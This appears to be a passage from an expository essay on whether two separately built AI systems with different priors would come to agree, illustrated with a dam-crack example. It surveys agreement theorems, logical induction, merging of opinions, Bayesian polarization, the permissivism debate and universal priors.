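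But it only works where there is such a record. Two systems that forecast next week's reservoir levels could meet the condition within a few years. On a question that comes up once, or whose answer nobody will learn for a century, they have no past outcomes to calibrate against. For that kind of question, Collina and colleagues instead assume Bayesians with a shared and correct prior, who meet the condition automatically.

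Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked what agreement costs when the agents have different priors and no such record. For two agents with unlimited computing power and one task that has D possible states, the number of messages is of order

D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

At ε = δ = 0.1, the last term is 10,000. The problem is D, the number of possible states, which doesn't appear in Aaronson's limit. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a dam give more than a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. With N agents and M tasks, the order rises to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns. Nayebi also proved a lower bound, which rules out any general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large.

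The two dam systems had different priors and remained at 0.6 and 0.14 after exchanging estimates. Agents in Nayebi's framework can reach agreement despite different priors because they can find a common prior, however far apart they began. The theorem therefore gives the resources needed for agreement between agents that want to cooperate and will reason from the prior they find. It doesn't show that rational agents must adopt that prior.

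### What logical inductors must agree on

Many of these results concern systems that have different evidence and talk to each other. Two systems with the same evidence may still disagree about what follows from it. A theory of reasoning about unproved statements has to describe how such disagreements change as the systems think for longer, and the best-developed theory of this kind is logical induction.

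Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its current prices. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* proves more and more theorems. Suppose the reasoner kept "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents even after the proof had appeared. A trader could then buy a share every day and gain 50 cents a day forever. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited gains from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard for any deductive process, though their program needs too much computation to be practical.

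Two logical inductors that work from the same consistent axioms agree in the limit on every statement the axioms prove or refute. Each inductor's probability for a given statement must converge, because if it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. Both probabilities tend to 1 if the axioms prove the statement and to 0 if they refute it.

The two inductors agree on some questions long before the answers are proved. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. The inductors could confirm this for any particular input by running the program, but that might take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that both inductors still learn the pattern, so that once n is large enough, each gives the claim about the nth input a probability close to 1 by day n. The researchers compare this to the mathematician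 G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. The inductors also learn that the probabilities of the three possible outputs should add up to 1, even when they can't predict the output. If some distant digits of π look random to both inductors, each will give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

None of these guarantees specifies a date by which it must hold. However we change a logical inductor's probabilities on a finite number of days, it remains a logical inductor. Two inductors could therefore contradict each other on every known theorem for a million years and both still meet the standard, so someone who has to decide about the reservoir this winter can't rely on these guarantees.

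The disagreement over provable statements can also continue forever by moving to new statements. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a counterexample that shows this. Let the nth statement be "on day n, the slow inductor gives this statement a probability below 1/2". If the slow inductor gave it much less than 1/2, the statement would be true and traders would buy it, and if it gave much more, the statement would be false and they would sell. Its probabilities for these statements therefore approach 1/2. A faster inductor, built to withstand traders who have time to calculate the slow one's probabilities, gives the nth statement a probability close to the correct value of 0 or 1 on day n. The slow inductor eventually catches up on each statement, but the gap on the newest statement stays near 1/2.

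The average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. The average of these two gives about 3/4 to the true statements and 1/4 to the false ones, so a trader could buy everything priced near 3/4 and win every time. Extra time can make up for the difference in speed, however. According to a theorem in another Alignment Forum post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an ordinary inductor's probabilities, read only on much later and ever more widely spaced days, meet the standard for an inductor that has to withstand far more powerful traders.

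Some statements can't be proved or disproved from the axioms, however long anyone thinks. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, neither follows from his other four postulates nor contradicts them. A logical inductor's probability for such a statement must settle strictly between 0 and 1, but the standard doesn't determine the value. The usual way to build an inductor is to set its probabilities as prices from which a pool of traders can't profit. If we add a well-funded trader who buys the postulate below 0.2 and sells it above, the probability settles at 0.2. A threshold of 0.8 would make it settle at 0.8 instead.

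A statement's simplicity restricts this freedom only a little. If the shortest program that prints an open statement is κ bits long, an inductor's final probability for it lies between C × 2^(−κ) and 1 − C × 2^(−κ). The positive constant C can differ between inductors and be as small as we like, so there is no general limit on how far apart two inductors' final probabilities can be.

Logical inductors can also take in observations as extra axioms and remain logical inductors. If two of them add the whole dam file and the laws of mechanics, they will eventually agree on the highest stress in the wall, because those axioms determine it. But the axioms neither imply nor rule out a hidden crack, so the two inductors' probabilities for one could settle permanently at 0.6 and 0.14.

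## Theorems for reasoners who start from different priors

The dam systems stayed at 0.6 and 0.14 because they had only one file to read. If they could watch the same gauges for years, we might expect their different starting odds to matter less and less. Bayesians have often used this expectation to answer the complaint that priors are subjective. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that people call empirical research objective partly because initially different opinions merge. Nielsen and Stewart quote this remark in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* and argue that the mathematics supports much less than the remark suggests.

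### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. Two exact Bayesians with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, such as daily gauge readings. After each observation, the *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event in the rest of the stream. It is 0 if they agree about everything still to come, and 1 if one is certain of something to which the other assigns probability 0. Blackwell and Dubins found a condition under which the first reasoner can be certain, before seeing any data, that this distance will shrink to zero, which is called *merging of opinions*.

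The condition is that the second reasoner must not rule out anything the first considers possible. More exactly, any event with probability 0 under the second prior must also have probability 0 under the first. Mathematicians then call the first prior *absolutely continuous* with respect to the second. If this holds in both directions, both reasoners expect their opinions to merge. The priors can otherwise be very different, for example with one giving an event a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01.

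QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof that tracks one number, the probability that the first reasoner's prior gave to the data so far divided by the probability that the second's gave to them. Each new observation multiplies this number by the ratio of the two reasoners' predictions for that observation. Under the condition, the first reasoner is certain that the number will settle at some positive value. It could not settle if the reasoners kept making clearly different predictions, so their predictions must converge.

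A coin of unknown bias shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each reasoner starts with a *Beta prior*, a distribution over the coin's possible biases that has two parameters, α and β. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(α + h) / (α + β + n)

The parameters therefore act as counts of imaginary earlier tosses, α heads and β tails. A Beta(1,1) prior makes every bias equally likely, while a Beta(9,1) prior strongly favours heads.

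| Data so far | Prediction from Beta(1,1) | Prediction from Beta(9,1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 70 heads in 100 tosses | 0.696 | 0.718 | 0.022 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.002 |

Predictions about the whole future take longer to merge than predictions about the next toss. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior, who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their predictions about the whole future is still 0.23. Their probabilities that the long-run share of heads will be above about 0.64 differ by that amount. In this model, after n tosses, the gap on the next toss shrinks in proportion to 1/n but the total variation distance only in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting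 that distance to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. In another of QuantEcon's simulations, 80 coins had biases drawn at random from the sceptic's prior. The average distance was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. The distance shrank most slowly for coins that landed heads less than once in 250 tosses, a bias the optimist had considered extremely unlikely.

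The opinions of a whole group can also merge, even when its members are uncertain of their evidence. Stewart and Nielsen prove this in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* for members who update by Jeffrey's rule, which handles uncertain evidence. The group can include any finite number of reasoners and every weighted average of their priors, as long as all of them agree on which events have probability 0. They must also assign the same new probabilities to the uncertain evidence each time, and none of them may expect those probabilities to drift up or down.

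### How demanding the condition is

Suppose one reasoner is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Their predictions for the next toss will always differ by 0.45, however many tosses they see. Both give every finite run of heads and tails a positive probability, but each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads that the other expects. We therefore can't confirm the Blackwell–Dubins condition just by checking that two systems gave a positive probability to every file they might have received.

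Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a reasoner can be certain of merging with another only if its prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. Nielsen and Stewart object that this assumes a great deal of initial agreement, which no accepted principle of rationality requires. A reasoner can't meet the condition by giving every infinite sequence some probability, because there are too many of them. Even a reasoner who is sure that a coin is fair gives each infinite sequence of tosses a probability of 0. A universal prior at least gives some weight to every computable pattern.

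The theorem's conclusion also holds with probability 1 only according to the reasoner's own prior, so the theorem doesn't apply if the actual data belong to a set of sequences to which the reasoner gave probability 0. This happens even with the coin that lands heads 65% of the time, because a Beta prior spreads its probability over all the possible biases and gives probability 0 to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon points out that the sceptic and the optimist still come to agree about this coin, but because of a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both of their posteriors approach the same narrow bell curve around the observed share of heads.

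### Shared evidence can widen a gap

The same evidence can move two exact Bayesians' probabilities further apart over any finite period. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 compete in one party's primary, and candidates 3 and 4 in the other's. The experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
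|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first expert considers candidate 1 the weakest of the four and so thinks the first party chose badly, while the second expert considers candidate 1 the strongest and thinks the party chose well. Both have updated correctly, and the gap between their forecasts of which party will win has doubled from 1/6 to 1/3.

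Nielsen and Stewart call this *polarization*. It occurs exactly when the expert with the lower probability has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the other expert has one above 1. Here the ratios are 0.7 and about 1.43. The two dam systems couldn't polarize in this sense because they shared a ratio of 3/2, which raised both systems' probabilities of a crack. Even so, the gap between their probabilities grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.46.

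Reasoners who start in complete agreement about a claim can polarize too. Suppose one reasoner gives an event G a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Both are about to see the toss of a coin that they consider fair and unconnected with G. The coin "matches" G if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and it lands tails. Both reasoners give the claim that the coin matches G a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. The reasoners can therefore foresee that they will disagree sharply whichever way the coin lands.

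An ordinary instrument can produce the same pattern without an artificial claim. Suppose the dam has an old gauge that reads high if the wall is cracked and low if it is sound, unless the installer wired it backwards. Both systems start with a probability of 0.5 that the wall is cracked, but one puts the probability that the wiring is correct at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If the gauge reads high, the first system raises its probability of a crack to 0.9 and the second lowers its probability to 0.1.

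In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Two psychologists later wrote that no imaginable normative strategy for handling evidence would produce this behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that claim by showing that Bayesian updating can produce this kind of polarization. The people in the experiment may still have reasoned badly if they lacked good grounds for trusting some studies more than others.

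### Consensus or polarization

Nielsen and Stewart's Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law addresses whether polarization lasts in the long run. It replaces the Blackwell–Dubins condition with a weaker one, that the second reasoner must not rule out any finite body of evidence the first considers possible. The law also requires that the evidence keep growing and eventually settle every question under discussion.

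Any prior P can then be split into two parts by comparing it with another prior Q:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ assigns probability 1 to an event to which Q assigns probability 0. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of P meets the Blackwell–Dubins condition. A reasoner with prior P must assign probability δ to merging with the other reasoner and probability 1 − δ to a total variation distance that rises to 1. The reasoner therefore assigns probability 0 to any other outcome, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or oscillates forever.

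Suppose, for example, that two reasoners watch a machine print heads or tails. The second treats it as a coin of unknown bias. The first gives that theory a probability of 0.8 and gives 0.2 to the theory that the machine alternates strictly forever. The second gives every finite alternating run a positive probability but gives endless alternation a probability of 0, so δ is 0.8. If the machine does alternate, the first becomes almost certain of each next result, while the second keeps giving heads a probability close to 1/2 however many results it sees.

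Evidence rarely settles everything in practice, but if two exact Bayesians shared evidence that would, the law implies that a moderate gap, like the dam systems' 0.6 and 0.14, could only be temporary. A permanent disagreement would look more serious, because it would mean that one of them had ruled out from the start what the other came to believe.

### Agreement through shared tests

The Blackwell–Dubins condition refers to every event the two priors could describe, which makes it hard to say what the reasoners have in common. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives a more concrete account for reasoners with computable priors, meaning a program can calculate the probability of any finite run of data to any desired precision.

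The account uses *algorithmic randomness*. Roughly, an infinite stream of data is random relative to a prior if it has none of the patterns that a program could specify and to which the prior gives probability 0. In one version of the definition, which uses bets much as logical induction does, a stream is random if no computable betting strategy can win unlimited money on it at odds set by the prior. If the prior describes a fair coin, the random streams are unpredictable from one toss to the next, but half of the tosses come up heads in the long run. The long-run share is a third if the prior describes a coin with a one-in-three chance of heads.

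Zaffora Blando proved that if every stream that is random for the first reasoner is also random for the second, the first can be certain that they will merge. The proof works for all the main definitions of randomness except the weakest, which doesn't require the share of heads to settle at its expected value. Two reasoners can also agree on which finite runs of data are possible but have no random streams in common, and they then expect to remain as far apart as they can be. This happens if one is sure that the coin is fair and the other is sure that heads has a one-in-three chance.

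This result helps explain what the Blackwell–Dubins condition requires. Two systems may disagree about the chance of almost everything and still satisfy it, provided they expect the data to obey the same broad statistical laws. The result doesn't add any new pairs of reasoners that merge, because for the definitions that work, agreement about randomness implies the Blackwell–Dubins condition.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strict standard of calibration must eventually agree, whatever priors the forecasters started from. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee agreement. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated, and so is one who alternates correctly between 0 and 1. The strict standard also requires calibration on any set of days that a computable rule can pick out in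 advance. The first forecaster fails it because a rule can pick out every second day, when it always rained but the forecast was 0.5.

To see why the forecasters agree, suppose that on infinitely many days one computable forecaster gives rain a probability of about 0.7 and another gives it about 0.5. A program could run both forecasting methods and pick out those days. To pass, the first forecaster needs rain on about 70% of them and the second needs it on about 50%, so at least one must fail. Collina and colleagues' agreement protocols rely on a similar conflict, but their condition involves far fewer tests and limits how long agreement takes.

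Dawid concluded that the agreed values can serve as objective probabilities for that sequence of events. They are objective only relative to a body of information, because a forecaster who can also see satellite images should give different values from one who has only past rainfall. The forecasts needn't concern repeated trials of the same event, so one could be about rain, the next about a pump and the next about a gauge.

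This is perhaps the most encouraging result for two separately built superintelligent systems. It doesn't require them to have similar priors or designs, and greater ability should help each find and correct patterns in its errors. If they kept disagreeing about a long series of observable events, at least one would be failing a test that someone could in principle write down.

However, no method is guaranteed to pass. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), a reply to Dawid's earlier work, proved that no prior ensures calibration whatever happens. *Asymptotic Calibration*, by Foster and Vohra, describes forecasting as a game against Nature, which Nature can always win if the forecaster isn't allowed to randomise. For example, Nature wins by making the weather wet whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5, and dry otherwise. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts,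 but markets and other AI systems do, so this could be a practical problem for systems whose predictions many others can read.

### Agreeing about the readings but not the cause

All these results concern events that the reasoners will eventually observe, but the dam's owner wants to know whether there is a crack, which is a hidden state. Suppose the gauge with the doubtful wiring reads high every day for ten years. Both systems will be almost certain that it will read high tomorrow, so their opinions about the readings have merged. But one will still put the probability of a crack at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, because both systems expected every further reading. This doesn't contradict the Consensus-or-Polarization Law, since the readings never settle whether the installer wired the gauge correctly.

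Those two systems disagreed strongly about the instrument, but *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even very slight uncertainty about how signals relate to a hidden state can be enough to make disagreement last. In the usual model of learning, everyone knows how often each signal occurs in each state. For example, everyone might know that a different gauge reads high on 70% of days if the wall is cracked and on 30% if it is sound. The long-run share of high readings would then identify the state, and the reasoners' priors would stop mattering.

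Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that each reasoner gives at least a little probability to every possible rate of high readings, whether or not the wall is cracked. They argue that this is more realistic. Traces of radioactive material at three sites would be strong evidence that a country had a secret nuclear programme, but traces in every building would make us suspect the detector. As the readings accumulate, both reasoners learn the actual rate, r, and agree about all future readings. Their odds on a crack settle at

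prior odds × (density of r if cracked) / (density of r if sound)

where the density measures how strongly the reasoner expected a rate close to r. Once both know r, more readings can't change these odds, so any influence that the prior still has is permanent.

One of their examples, applied to the dam, shows how large the remaining gap can be. System A initially gives a crack a probability of 1/3 and expects high readings on 70% of days if the wall is cracked and 30% if it is sound. System B starts at 2/3 and expects 71% if the wall is cracked and 29% if it is sound. Each is 99% sure that the rate will be within a quarter of a percentage point of what it expects, and spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible rates.

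| Actual rate of high readings | A's final probability of a crack | B's final probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 71% | 1/3 | Almost 1 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30% | Almost 0 | 2/3 |
| 29% | 1/3 | Almost 0 |

A system that sees a rate it didn't expect treats the readings as uninformative and keeps its prior. So the systems always end up at least about 1/3 apart. Before they see any readings, each is almost certain that it will learn the truth and that the other will not. The disagreement remains however small we make their uncertainty and however close together we make their expected rates. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for every version of the usual model, some arbitrarily small change of this kind destroys long-run agreement.

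Only some kinds of change have this effect, however. In their main family of cases, it depends on the *tail* of each reasoner's uncertainty, meaning how quickly the density falls away from the expected rate. Suppose both systems start with a probability of 1/2 that the wall is cracked. System A expects 60% high readings from a cracked wall and 40% from a sound one, while system B expects 80% and 20%. The actual rate turns out to be 60%, so A becomes almost certain of a crack. For B, this rate is unexpected either way, because it is 20 percentage points below the rate B expected from a cracked wall and 40 points above the rate it expected from a sound one.

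If B's density falls with the square of the distance, a rate twice as far away is only four times less likely. B ends with odds of 4:1 on a crack, a probability of 0.8, and shrinking B's overall uncertainty hardly changes this. If B's uncertainty instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the same comparison gives odds of more than 20 billion to one, so B agrees with A. Agreement is fragile with polynomial tails, as in the Pareto and t-distributions, and robust with exponential tails, as in the normal and exponential distributions. Even with polynomial tails, the disagreement in this family shrinks as the two systems' expected rates get closer.

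Polynomial tails are an ordinary assumption. A t-distribution has them, and it arises when someone believes that errors follow a normal distribution but doesn't know how large they tend to be. A system that is sure of its model of the gauge can use surprising data to learn about the wall, while a system that doubts the model has to use the same data to learn about both, and may never separate the two. A more intelligent system may well have better reason to take such doubts seriously, so we shouldn't assume that greater intelligence makes this kind of disagreement less likely.

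The disagreement can also stay hidden for a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when the usual model would produce agreement and the extra uncertainty is small enough, the reasoners' beliefs about the state are very close for a long intermediate period. A moderate number of readings gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which both reasoners interpret in much the same way. Their beliefs may separate later, when the estimate becomes precise enough for their different assumptions to matter. The owner could therefore find the systems in close agreement after a thousand readings and far apart after a million.

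### Repeated observations and single cases

Two capable systems that share years of data from the reservoir should come to agree about next week's water level, the number of wet days in a typical March and how often a common type of pump fails. Each question belongs to a long series of similar questions whose outcomes both systems will see. The theorems don't guarantee agreement in every case, but lasting disagreement would require one system to have ruled out what happens, or to keep failing a test that the other passes.

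There is no such guarantee for a one-off event, such as whether this wall will give way this winter. The outcome may make the systems agree, but it comes too late to help the owner decide whether to drain the reservoir. Records of other dams help only if the systems agree on which of those dams are similar enough to this one.

Causes raise a different difficulty, because two explanations can predict the same observations. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of economists who might agree on what future studies of similar policies will report but disagree about what a particular policy would do, because they differ on how reliable such studies are. Similarly, two systems could predict the seepage equally well while one attributes it to a crack and the other to a blocked drain. Interpretation is harder still. If an engineer wrote in 1931 that the east section was "satisfactory for now",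 later readings are unlikely to settle what the engineer meant.

Some questions can move from the second group to the first. Drilling into the wall would let both systems observe the crack, which is now hidden, and would probably end their disagreement within a day. More intelligent systems should be better at finding tests like this, where their rival explanations predict different results. If no such test exists, or the owner can't wait for one, the systems' answers will still depend on their priors.

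## Arguments over whether evidence fixes one rational belief

The dam systems ended at 0.6 and 0.14 because they started at 0.5 and 0.1, and none of the theorems shows that either starting point was a mistake. Some philosophers would say that at least one must have been, because whatever the systems knew before the file arrived justified only one probability of a crack. On this view, two perfect reasoners would have started from that probability and agreed after reading the file.

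*Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one degree of belief rational. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can make more than one rational. Both views concern a reasoner's total evidence, so both allow that two systems that had studied different dams could reasonably disagree. Smith (2023) points out in *Permissivism* that permissivists need only some cases in which more than one degree of belief is rational. They can accept that everyone should give a fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. A defender of uniqueness has to hold that there is a single rational answer in every case, however sparse or confusing the evidence.

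### The argument from arbitrariness

Roger White's 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness" started the current debate. White imagines a juror who thinks the evidence makes it equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and to believe that the defendant is innocent. Instead of weighing the evidence, the juror could take a pill that produces one of these beliefs at random. Either belief would count as rational, but nobody would expect a belief chosen at random to be a good guide to what happened. White concludes that the evidence can't make both beliefs rational.

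Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends a version of permissivism that avoids this problem. People have different *epistemic standards*, which are ways of forming beliefs from evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. A Bayesian's standards are its prior. A juror's standards support one verdict, so the juror has good reason to prefer them to the pill. Another juror with different but reasonable standards may rationally reach the opposite verdict.

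In the dam example, the first system gives a crack a probability of 0.6, so it expects a squared error of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and about 0.45 if it reports 0.14. It would therefore be foolish, by its own standards, to choose between the two numbers at random. But the second system gives a crack a probability of 0.14, so the same calculation leads it to expect 0.14 to be the more accurate report.

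This symmetry still worries many philosophers. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem, because White's question about beliefs also applies to standards. If other standards would have been just as reasonable, why should a reasoner trust the ones it happens to have?

### Arguments for more than one rational belief

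Permissivists often start with examples. Gideon Rosen thought it obvious that reasonable people can disagree on the same evidence, as jurors do about guilt and palaeontologists do about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman pointed out that such people rarely share all their evidence, since each juror brings different experience to the trial. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case, because palaeontologists read the same books and papers. If small differences in their lives counted as relevant evidence, a philosopher who knew the layout of more grocery stores in Ohio might be better informed about dinosaurs in some respects than a palaeontologist.

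However, we shouldn't rely much on these examples. As Smith reports, Nathan Ballantyne has suggested that when we call both jurors rational, we may be judging them as people rather than their verdicts in this case, and a generally rational person can still make a mistake.

A better argument against uniqueness is that, if it holds for degrees of belief, there is exactly one rational probability, to as many decimal places as we like, that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. Schoenfield finds it mysterious what could make one number correct. General principles such as preferring the best explanation don't determine it. Plain belief raises the same difficulty. If 28 black ravens are enough to justify believing that all ravens are black and 27 are not, it is hard to see how any reasoner could discover this.

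Defenders of uniqueness can reply that vague evidence calls for a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6. This makes the demand less strange, but we can still ask what fixes each endpoint. Smith also notes that such ranges have their own difficulties, so many defenders of uniqueness prefer to avoid them.

Thomas Kelly's argument for permissivism starts from William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. These aims conflict, and Kelly holds that no single way of weighing them is the rational one. If a true belief scores 1 point, a false belief loses w points and suspending judgment scores 0, then believing a claim is worthwhile when its probability is above w/(1 + w). At a probability of 0.85, someone who sets w at 4 should believe the claim because the threshold is 0.8, while someone who sets w at 9 should suspend judgment because the threshold is 0.9.

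But these two people agree about the probability. Kelly's argument could explain why one system reports a crack and another declines to answer, but it could explain the gap between 0.6 and 0.14 only if attitudes to error also affect which prior a reasoner should have. That further claim is more disputed.

Smith also describes a case of Matthew Kopec's in which a belief makes itself true. A scientist with a reliable mind-reading device will put a cat in a box if and only if you come to believe they will. You could rationally believe that the cat will go in or that it won't, and you would be right either way. The case seems to refute uniqueness as a universal claim. It matters for AI forecasts that influence what they predict, such as a widely read warning of a bank run, but not for forecasts that don't, such as a prediction that a dam will crack.

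Permissivism therefore seems more plausible for a messy file like the dam's, mainly because nobody has explained what would make one exact number correct. Schoenfield suggests in the abstract of a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, that on some views the disagreement between the two sides is almost entirely about words. In practice, it matters more to the dam's owner whether anyone can write down the right prior. Even if uniqueness is true, it would lead two superintelligent systems to agree only if both could find that prior.

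### The universal prior

Rudolf Carnap tried to derive rational probabilities from logical principles, and Schoenfield considers the attempt a failure. The best formal candidate today is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It applies to any data we can write as a string of 0s and 1s, and it formalizes the old idea that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.

We start with a *universal machine*, a computer that can carry out any computation if we give it the right program. Imagine choosing its program one bit at a time by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The prior weight of a string x is the chance that the machine's output starts with x:

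weight of x = sum of 2^(−length of p)

The sum covers every program p that makes the machine print x, leaving out programs that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter one. A 10-bit program contributes 32 times as much as a 15-bit program. To predict the next bit after x, we divide the weight of x followed by a 1 by the weight of x. (The weights fall short of true probabilities because some programs stop printing. Several ways of rescaling them exist, and the figures below ignore this.)

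*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains the main difficulty using a string of ten zeros. In Python, a two-line program can print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros followed by endless ones takes a longer program. A prior based on Python should therefore assign a higher probability to another zero than to a one. But we could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction and endless zeros take more work to describe. A prior based on that language would assign the higher probability to a one. Both languages can express every computation, and Solomonoff's theory gives no rule for choosing between them.

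The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about words. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and we have already observed it, or blue and we haven't. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" sounds simpler than "all emeralds are grue" only because our language has a basic word for green.

### What a 200-bit translator costs

The choice of machine has a limited effect on the prior. Suppose a 200-bit translator lets machine U run any program written for machine V. Each V program then runs on U with the translator in front, which adds 200 bits to its length, so U's prior gives every string at least 2^(−200) times the weight that V's prior gives it. If a translator in the other direction also takes 200 bits, the two weights differ by a factor of at most 2^200.

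That factor stays fixed however much data arrives, but it is about 1.6 × 10^60, even though a 200-bit translator is small, with about as much information as 25 typed characters. Suppose V's prior gives two explanations of the seepage even odds, and U's prior puts the odds at 2^200 to 1 against the first. Someone using U would need 127 independent readings, each three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, to return to about even odds. If U favoured one explanation and V the other, their odds could differ by a factor of up to 2^400.

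The limit is much more reassuring for long series of predictions. We can measure a forecaster's loss in bits. A forecaster loses one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4. However much data arrives, U's total loss can exceed V's by at most 200 bits. Over a million predictions, that is an average excess of at most 0.0002 bits per prediction.

However, the limit does not restrict when those 200 bits are lost. U could give the actual outcome half as much probability as V does in each of the first 200 forecasts, which would take two centuries if the systems made one important forecast a year. Forecasts about a crack that nobody ever observes may never count toward the total.

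Priors based on different machines also satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition, because anything with zero probability under one has zero probability under the others. People who use these priors can therefore be certain that their opinions will merge. But Neth notes that this doesn't make it more reasonable to expect the next emerald to be green after seeing any finite number of emeralds.

### When the choice of machine affects what an agent does

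Predictions improve because data keep arriving whatever the forecaster believes, but an agent that acts may never see the evidence that would correct its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can affect AIXI, the ideal agent that combines a universal prior with perfect planning.

Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI stick to almost any routine we choose. Suppose the routine is to keep the reservoir full, and rewards run from 0 to 1. We choose a machine whose prior gives great weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but never rewards it again if it deviates. While the agent follows the routine, its observations are equally likely in this world and in an ordinary one, so they never reduce the weight of the punishing world. In one version of the prior, the agent expects less than 0.01 from any other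 action, so it won't drain the reservoir while it expects more than that from the routine.

This prior still gives some weight to every computable world. Programs for an ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the bad one. With 200 extra bits, the threat could be strong enough to keep the agent on the routine unless its expected reward fell to 2^(−200). Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which an agent that lives for 200 steps and chooses between two actions at each step considers all its plans equally good. This also takes 200 extra bits.

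AIXI's predictions about its own routine still become accurate, but it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two such agents could start with the same information and plan perfectly, yet one would drain the reservoir and the other never would. From then on they would receive different evidence. Adding a drive to explore would help, but Leike and Hutter warn that the agent may then take actions it knows are likely to have extremely bad results.

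Even a ranking of the two agents by intelligence can depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, which depends on that choice. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI agent built on one machine can score almost as low as possible when the weights come from another.

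Leike and Hutter suggest ruling out such machines as unnatural by requiring short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking of this kind exists.

### Neth's dilemma

A second problem with the universal prior is that no program can calculate it, because that would require determining what every possible program eventually prints. A real system can only approximate the prior, for example by searching for short programs and stopping after a fixed time.

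Neth argues that supporters of universal priors can't answer two objections at once. If someone objects that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, they reply that different universal priors merge in the long run. If someone objects that nobody can calculate these priors, they reply that computable approximations are good enough, but those approximations don't have to merge, so the first reply doesn't apply to them.

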